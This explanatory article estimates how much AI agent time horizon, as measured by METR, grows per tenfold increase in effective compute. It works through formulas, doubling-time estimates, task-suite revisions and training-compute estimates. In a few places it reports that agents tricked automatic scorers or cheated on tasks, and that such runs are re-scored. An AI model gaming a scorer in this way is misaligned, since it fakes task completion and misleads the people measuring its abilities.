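# How much AI agent time horizon grows per tenfold increase in effective compute

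## What the ratio measures and how to calculate it

AI developers train each new generation of models with more computing power and better methods, and the resulting systems can finish longer tasks on their own. Dividing the growth in task length by the growth in those inputs gives a ratio, the gain in task length per tenfold increase in input. Forecasters want this ratio because some of the chips, money and electricity that will go into 2030's models are visible years before the models themselves.

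The output side of the ratio is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and so on. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paired each with the time a skilled professional needs for it. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run about thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. Each agent attempted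 each task about eight times.

To turn successes and failures into one number, the authors fitted a curve for each agent:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. The time horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

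That is a factor of 3,300, and factors this large are easier to count in *orders of magnitude*, which are logarithms to base ten. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, a factor of a hundred is two, and a factor of 3,300 is about three and a half. When factors are multiplied, their orders of magnitude add.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human in the comparison is more like a new hire or a freelancer than someone who knows the project, and that horizons in other fields differ considerably. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do any two hours of anyone's work. METR (2026) adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more labour to fix. A ratio with the horizon as its numerator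 thus measures gains in task length, and converting those gains into economic value is a separate problem.

Uncertainty about the level of the horizon has a limited effect on the ratio, because the growth rate would not change if every horizon were too long by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues also computed the horizon at 80% success, which is four to six times shorter, and found nearly the same doubling time (204 days against 207).

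### The inputs

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. By convention, it includes only the final training run, which produces the released model, and not earlier experiments.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the factor by which better methods and data cut the training compute needed for a given performance. One can estimate it by working out how much more training compute the old method would have needed to match the new one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, did this for GPT-4o and the newer o1, an early *reasoning model* (a model that learned by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers). On three science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models were worth something like a tenfold increase in training compute. The factor can differ between tasks. A method that multiplies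 efficiency by ten on mathematics problems may do much less for long software tasks, and the ratio should be calculated with the factor for long software tasks.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a reference year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in the reference year, and a year later trains another with five times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient. The second model's effective compute is 15 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. The choice of reference year doesn't affect how fast effective compute grows.

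### The formula

Suppose the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to some power γ (gamma). This power is the *horizon elasticity*. Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplier and the product of compute and efficiency into a sum, which leaves

γ = (yearly growth of the horizon) ÷ (yearly growth of training compute + yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency)

with all three growth rates in orders of magnitude a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the same relation more generally. They assume only that the horizon is some smooth function of effective compute, and differentiate. In their version γ is the local slope of that function, and it may be different at different levels of compute.

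For example, Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon has doubled every 207 days over the long run, which is 365 ÷ 207 = 1.76 doublings a year. Each doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so the horizon grows by 0.53 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.4.

For the inputs, take training compute growing 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year. Together they make 15x, and in orders of magnitude that is 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 a year. Then

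γ = 0.53 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.45

A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.45, or about 2.8, which is about 1.5 doublings. At a growth rate of 15x a year, effective compute takes roughly ten months to increase tenfold.

The table gives the rules for moving between the forms in which people quote these numbers.

| From | To | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
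| Doubling time in days | Doublings a year | 365 ÷ days | 207 → 1.76 |
| Doublings a year | Orders of magnitude a year | × 0.301 | 1.76 → 0.53 |
| Orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor | 10^orders | 0.53 → 3.4x |
| γ | Gain in horizon per tenfold effective compute | 10^γ | 0.45 → 2.8x |
| γ | Doublings per tenfold | × 3.32 | 0.45 → 1.5 |
| γ | Effective compute needed for one doubling of the horizon | 2^(1/γ) | 0.45 → about 4.6x |

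Each rule also works in reverse. For example, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent horizon growth at about 10x a year. That is one order of magnitude, or 3.32 doublings, per year, which gives a doubling time of about 110 days.

The 5x and 3x are illustrative, and changing them changes the result. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly 10x a year. At that rate, one year's growth is one order of magnitude, so γ is 0.53 and the gain per tenfold increase is 3.4x instead of 2.8x. In one conversion they assume four doublings a year, or 16x, which lowers γ to 0.44. Whitfill and colleagues instead use families of models that differ in size but share a training method, and get 0.454. This is close to the value in the worked example, but the match is weak evidence because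 a different round number for efficiency would have removed it.

### Three denominators

People say "per 10x compute" and mean at least three different things.

The simplest denominator is training compute alone. With the horizon trend and the 5x from the example, the ratio is 0.53 ÷ 0.70 = 0.76, so a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a 5.8x longer horizon. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and finds a slope of 0.694, or about 5x per tenfold increase. With only four GPT models, the slope falls to 0.509, or 3.2x. The author qualified the title with "kind of" because newer models also had better algorithms. For example, Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

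In the worked example, training compute grows 5x a year, so it takes 1.43 years to grow tenfold. Efficiency grows 4.8x over the same period, so effective compute grows about 48x. Raising 48 to the power 0.45 gives the 5.8x above. On these numbers, a developer who used ten times as much compute with unchanged methods would increase time horizon only 2.8x.

Applying a ratio calculated from training compute alone to growth in effective compute counts algorithmic progress twice. For example, applying the training-compute ratio of 0.76 to effective compute growing 15x a year would imply that the horizon grows 7.8x a year, although the ratio was calculated from a horizon trend of 3.4x a year.

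The third candidate is *research compute*, which is all the compute a developer uses for training and experiments, but not for serving users. It is much larger than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on it in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The two can also move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it when experiments are included.

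Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 next to the horizons of its models and found that the two lines have nearly the same slope. The ratio is therefore close to 1, meaning that tenfold research compute goes with a roughly tenfold horizon. They built the compute series from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, but had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how much of their capacity it used, so a more precise ratio would be hard to justify.

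| Denominator | Its growth, in orders of magnitude a year | Ratio | Horizon gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 0.70 | 0.76 | 5.8x |
| Effective compute | 1.18 | 0.45 | 2.8x |
| Research compute (OpenAI) | about the same as the horizon | about 1 | about 10x |

The ratio for research compute is much higher than the one for effective compute because, in Whitfill and colleagues' model, research compute goes into both larger training runs and the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If each tenfold increase in experimental compute eventually improves efficiency by *k* orders of magnitude, the ratio for research compute is γ × (1 + *k*). They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *k* at OpenAI, though it comes from a version of the model that also includes researchers' labour. With γ at 0.45, this gives a ratio of 0.88, close to the slope in the data.

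Using either training compute alone or research compute as the denominator leaves out algorithmic progress and so attributes its effects to compute. If a developer always spent the same share of its research compute on final training runs, the two would grow at the same rate and give the same ratio. The ratios in the table differ (0.76 and 1) because one uses an industry-wide growth rate and the other uses data from a single company.

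Only γ, the ratio for effective compute, separates the horizon's response to effective compute from algorithmic progress. Calculating it requires an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which is the hardest input to measure.

### What a stable ratio would mean

The formula gives a ratio even if no law connects the horizon to effective compute. The horizon follows a *power law* if and only if γ is the same at every level of effective compute. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. With γ at 0.45 and a starting horizon of one hour, three successive tenfold increases in effective compute give horizons of about 2.8, 8 and 22 hours. If the line bends, later tenfold increases multiply the horizon by more or less than the first did, and a ratio calculated from past data gives wrong predictions.

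Steady trends over time are weak evidence for a law linking time horizon to compute. Two quantities that both grow exponentially have a constant ratio of growth rates even if neither affects the other. In the forum post on training compute, task length correlated better with release date than with compute, which surprised the author. A reply suggested that this is partly because METR had selected frontier models, so compute and release date rose together. It added that models of many sizes, each well designed for its size, would plausibly show a much tighter link to compute. Testing such models would be better because compute could vary among models released at the same time.

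There are also reasons to expect the trend to bend upward. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding entirely. The project thinks the horizon should eventually rise to infinity, because at some point AI systems will outperform humans at tasks of every length. In the formula, γ would rise without limit. The project also expects AI to speed up AI research, which could make the horizon grow faster even with γ constant, because algorithmic efficiency would grow faster. Both effects would look like an accelerating trend, and distinguishing them would require all the formula's inputs.

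If γ holds steady, the horizon will grow more slowly when effective compute does. Suppose growth in training compute slowed from 5x to 2.5x a year, which is how fast the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing, according to Epoch AI. With efficiency still improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow 7.5x a year, and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 207 days to about 278. If efficiency gains also depend on experiments that need compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, they would slow too, and the doubling time would be even longer.

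## Estimating how fast the time horizon grows

The worked example used a horizon doubling time of 207 days. METR has since published an estimate as short as 89 days, which would more than double γ if the other inputs stayed the same. Choosing between these figures requires understanding how METR estimates a growth rate from results on individual tasks.

### From task results to a horizon

To measure how long tasks take humans, Kwa and colleagues first collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from engineers and security specialists with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. This averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no timings for them.

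Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each (METR now makes six runs per task, down from eight). METR scores each run as a success or a failure, using human performance as the pass mark for tasks with a continuous score. Reviewers also look for and re-score runs in which the agent tricked the scorer instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit the S-shaped curve and find where it crosses 50%. The steepness of the curve, β, turns out to matter for some later disputes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts it at roughly 0.6 on average for METR's tasks, with task length counted in doublings. On that curve an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds in 65% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 35% of attempts at four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% at tasks of about 24 minutes. In general the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of

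2^(1.39/β)

which is about 5 when β is 0.6. If β is the same for every model, the two horizons grow at the same rate. If newer models have flatter curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly.

Success rates also vary a lot between tasks of the same length, which the smooth curve doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

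### From horizons to a doubling time

For models that were state of the art when they came out, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by ordinary regression. The slope is in doublings per day, and its inverse is the doubling time.

For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They calculated the interval by resampling the tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval is narrow even though a single model's horizon can easily be off by a factor of two, because the models share most of the error. If a sample contains easier tasks, every model's horizon rises, which moves the line up without changing its slope.

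According to METR, an exponential trend (a straight line on a log scale) fitted these data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But o3, the latest model in the paper, was further above that trend than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006).

In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks with re-estimated horizons for 14 models. METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new ones, because re-estimating them would have required significant changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 days on the old suite to 196.5 on the new one. The estimates for more recent models fell more, from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024.

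These figures slightly overstate how fast the time horizon grows. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a term in the fit that pulls parameters away from extreme values. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which makes the trend line less steep. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the cut grew steadily from nothing in early 2024 to 20% in late 2025, the 89-day doubling time would rise to about 93 days. Choosing a different start date changes the doubling time much more.

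METR's newest estimates are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which reports on recent public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days. It also puts the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week. Both figures are rounded and second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the January table.

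The last column of the table gives γ for each doubling time, assuming effective compute grew 15x a year throughout, as in the worked example.

| Models | What the estimate assumes | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | γ at 15x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original 170 tasks, one line for the whole period | 207 days (166–240) | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Since 2019, TH1.1 | Old horizons for the three oldest models | 196.5 days | 0.56 | 0.48 |
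| Since 2023, TH1.1 | New tasks throughout, earlier models left out | 130.8 days (107–161) | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Since 2024, TH1.1 | Under two years of models, no published interval | 88.6 days | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| Recent models, November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks, second-hand figure | about 110 days | 1.0 | 0.85 |

The gain in horizon per tenfold increase in effective compute rises from 2.8x in the first row to about 11x in the fourth. Some of that difference would disappear if the inputs also grew faster after 2024, so each estimate needs a doubling time and an input growth rate from the same period.

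### Choices that move the slope

The start date has the largest effect, and there is no neutral way to pick it. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from 2024 models alone. The 2024 doubling time could therefore be 143 or 185 days, even with the same tasks.

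Estimates from short periods are also more sensitive to errors in the latest horizons. At one doubling every 89 days, the models in TH1.1 since 2024 cover about seven or eight doublings. If the latest horizons were too long by a factor of two, one of those doublings would be an error, and the true doubling time would be around 100 days. The same error would matter much less over the thirteen or so doublings since 2019. But GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could hardly act as agents, have a lot of influence on a line fitted from 2019. The estimate since 2023 is a reasonable compromise, and unlike the one since 2024, it comes with an interval.

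Changing the required success rate from 50% to 80% made almost no difference to the long-run trend, but it can make a large difference for a single model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The ratio between the two is nearly 11, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found ratios of 4 to 6. A few models like this at the end of a short series could make the 50% and 80% trends diverge.

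The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR doesn't claim to cover every important release, and as of its May 2026 update it listed no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Keeping only models that set a record also tends to select lucky measurements, because when two models are equally capable, the one with luckier runs is more likely to set the record. A constant bias wouldn't affect the slope, but measurements have become noisier as horizons have grown, so the bias probably grows too and makes the line steeper.

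The task suite is harder to see as a choice, because METR had good reasons to change it. For TH1.1 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The table gives horizons in minutes before and after these changes.

| Model | Original suite | TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
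| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170–729) |

Estimated horizons on TH1.1 were lower for older models and higher for newer ones than on the original suite. Over the two years from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 34-fold (about five doublings) on the original suite and 89-fold (about six and a half) on TH1.1. METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents, but this explains little of the difference. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other, and the other two models' horizons each differed by a minute. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so have a slightly different trend.

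### Errors in the human times

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks. The resulting error matters for the growth rate mainly if it differs between long and short tasks.

Errors in the human task times could well distort the measured growth in time horizon. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. If the estimates for eight-hour tasks are twice as long as they should be while the times for four-minute tasks are right, about one of the nearly seven doublings between four minutes and eight hours would be spurious.

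There is also a bias in the other direction, because METR calculates task length from successful attempts only, and people fail more at longer tasks. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks (under a minute) but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the rest. If a task takes successful people four hours but half of those who try it fail, it is harder than its length suggests. Counting the failures would increase the estimated lengths of long tasks the most, which would make growth look faster. METR left the failures out because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models.

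Results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from open-source projects, show how large such errors might get. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and found a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. The time estimates in SWE-bench Verified are for engineers who already know the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate the time a contractor would need, most of all on the easier problems. Weak models solve mainly easy problems, so this would make their measured horizons too short and overstate the growth to later models.

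### Other kinds of task

In 2025, METR compared domains to see whether software is unusual. It used nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long the questions take people. METR fitted the usual curve to benchmarks that had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels. If a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method, and always within a factor of two.

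On scientific questions, competition mathematics and programming, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, which put them about two years behind. Clumsy tools may be one reason these horizons were so short. On one such benchmark, 75% of failures were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks. Only Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

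The method did not work for video, because models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. Video length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a time horizon in minutes would be meaningless.

The spread of growth rates affects the ratio more than the spread of levels. Doubling every two months is 1.8 orders of magnitude a year, and doubling every six months is 0.6. Dividing both by the same growth in effective compute gives values of γ that differ by a factor of three. Part of this difference is noise, since METR regards each benchmark's result as fairly noisy, and part may be real, because a new training method can help much more in one domain than in another. Tesla's figure needs a separate calculation. Its system has its own training compute and methods, so its growth rate should not be divided by growth in the inputs to language models.

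All of these domains except driving rely on benchmarks, which are cheap to run and easy to score. METR points out that this also makes them easy to train for. It adds that benchmark makers may choose domains where they expect progress soon, which would bias the sample toward fast growth.

### The ceiling of the task suite

A suite measures a time horizon well when it has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. In February 2026, METR (2026) already described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Saturation makes scores bunch near the maximum on most benchmarks, but on METR's it makes the confidence intervals very wide, because the model fails too few tasks.

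METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier. This is weak evidence of a sudden acceleration because the interval around the estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or sixteen months of progress at the rate since 2023. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours (presumably the value before the March correction) to 8 or 20.

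Errors in the rated lengths of the longest tasks also don't affect all models alike. If METR mistakenly rates a two-day task as one day long, GPT-4's estimated horizon doesn't change, because GPT-4 would fail the task anyway, but the newest model's horizon can change a lot. The argument for trusting the slope more than the individual horizons is therefore weakest for the latest part of the trend, which is also the part people most want to know about. A few runs in which an agent cheated can also distort this part of the trend, because only a handful of long tasks determine the top of the curve.

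In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Gary Marcus responded to the excitement over this result by arguing, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that the tasks are too easy only if 50% success is enough, and that they leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80%. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours, which supports Marcus's point because it is well within the range of the tasks. For 2026 models on the TH1.1 suite, the 80% horizon is probably the better basis for a growth rate, although the 50% horizon is conventional.

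The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to attempt it. The November 2026 update did add much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes their lengths as estimated. The new suite can therefore measure longer horizons, but the reported work-week horizon depends on people's estimates of how long such tasks take.

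### Horizons on real research work

Naam, a technology writer, argues that all of these trends misrepresent real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, which have published how often their agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths. From this he derives 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. He also claims that the gap between the trends and real work is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

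He puts the gap at 33x for OpenAI and 41x for Google. Both factors compare real work with horizons converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, rather than with horizons METR measured. The conversion uses a rule of thumb that the horizon at 80% success doubles with every five points. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15x shorter than the four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but this compares different companies' models.

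METR's own work gives reasons to expect a gap of about this size. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real issues from METR's internal code, which contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix than the code's maintainers did. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI's estimates of task length refer to researchers who know the project, this difference alone could account for a 15x gap. METR gives two further reasons. Agents do worse on messier tasks, where feedback is unclear or they have to seek out information themselves. Their performance also drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

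A constant gap of any size would leave γ unchanged, so the gap affects the ratio only if it changes over time. Naam claims it is growing. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on their messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is evidence against Naam's claim, but even the messier tasks came from a benchmark. METR's comparison of domains did not settle whether benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or in growth rate.

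OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures that allow a rough check. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups and draw METR's curve through both points, once for each month:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
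|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend since 2023, while the 80% horizon hardly grew at all. The same data can support both Naam's conclusion and the opposite one because the curve flattened. If β were fixed at METR's average of 0.6, the rise in success rates would mean that both horizons doubled every three to four months.

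Two points determine each of these curves, so the calculation can't test whether the curve has the right shape. The 80% horizon is also an extrapolation from tasks of several hours down to about 15 minutes. Its agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted the data and this calculation uses no such adjustment.

A flatter curve could have a real cause, such as failures that have little to do with task length. OpenAI's success rates depend strongly on the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. An agent that can't do one kind of work will fail at even short tasks of that kind, which holds down the 80% horizon however much the agent improves at other work. The curve could also flatten if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, because measured success would then rise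 more slowly than ability.

In a more extreme case from its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Researchers can't fit a time horizon to tasks when every attempt fails, so the trend excludes this kind of work until models start to succeed at it.

If effective compute grows 15x a year, the five-month doubling time gives a γ of 0.61, and the 19-month doubling time gives 0.16. A tenfold increase in effective compute would multiply the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks by about 4 and the 80% horizon by 1.5. Seven months of data from one company are too little to justify replacing METR's trend with either number. But a forecast of how much research AI will do unsupervised should probably use the 80% horizon, and the benchmark trend could be several times too fast for that.

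## Estimating how fast training compute grows

The worked example assumed that training compute grows 5x a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate it. These estimates range from nearly exact to little better than guesses.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer publishes the size of a model and the amount of text it trained on, the calculation is simple:

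training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI grades most such estimates as high-precision, but they are mainly possible for open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

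For a model of unknown size, one can start from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × training time

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. This range alone makes a compute estimate uncertain by more than a factor of two, and the number of chips and the training time can also be uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilization, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

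When hardware details are unavailable, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known training compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the unknown model's score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For GPT-4.5, the method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the low end of the hardware-based range.

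Benchmark-based estimates also cause a problem when calculating γ, because they attribute some of the higher scores from better algorithms to extra compute. Adding a separate term for algorithmic efficiency then counts part of the progress twice. Epoch AI limits the problem by fitting the curves only to fairly efficient models, and it doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1 and o3.

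The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
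| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models (speculative) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Company statements |

The figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest known run, may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on vague public statements by xAI, the model's developer. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that many chip-hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the figure implies 57% utilization. At 35% utilization, the run would come to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

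### From single models to a growth rate

An error in a single compute estimate affects the measured growth rate less over a longer period. Suppose training compute really grows 5x a year and the last estimate in a series is off by up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction. The measured growth rate would be between 4.3x and 5.9x a year over five years, and between 3.4x and 7.4x over two years.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI summarised the growth of training compute as 4–5x a year. The table shows how the rate depends on which models are included, and its last row gives Epoch AI's latest figure.

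| Models | Period | Growth a year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) |
| Among the ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) |
| Among the ten largest at release | After 2018 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) |
| Among the ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5x (3–10) |
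| Frontier language models, latest figure | Since 2020 | about 5x (4–6) |

Some of these rates depend on a few unusual models. The 4.2x rate after 2018 excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their training compute on simulated games. Including them would lower the rate to 3.3x because they raise the starting point.

GPT-4 and Grok 4 both roughly fit growth of 4x to 5x a year since GPT-3. At 4x a year, the largest model at GPT-4's release would have used about 10^25 FLOP, and at 5x, about 3 × 10^25. GPT-4's estimated compute lies between the two. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, growth averages 4.3x a year, or 3.9x if Grok 4 used only 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

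The remaining disagreement has a modest effect on γ. With the 207-day doubling time and efficiency growing 3x a year, γ is 0.49 if training compute grows 4x a year and 0.42 if it grows 6x. Time horizon then grows between 2.6x and 3.1x per tenfold increase in effective compute.

Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 into its sources. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a log scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on one or more of them. Utilization may have added another 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had estimates of it.

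Developers can't keep lengthening training runs forever, because past some point they would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months, a length the leading runs will reach around 2027 on current trends. It estimates that training time for language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to 3.6x unless developers added chips faster.

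### The best agents are often not the largest models

The growth rates above are for the largest models, while METR's trend is for the best agents. Until about 2023 these were mostly the same models, but since then they have overlapped less.

Earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier.

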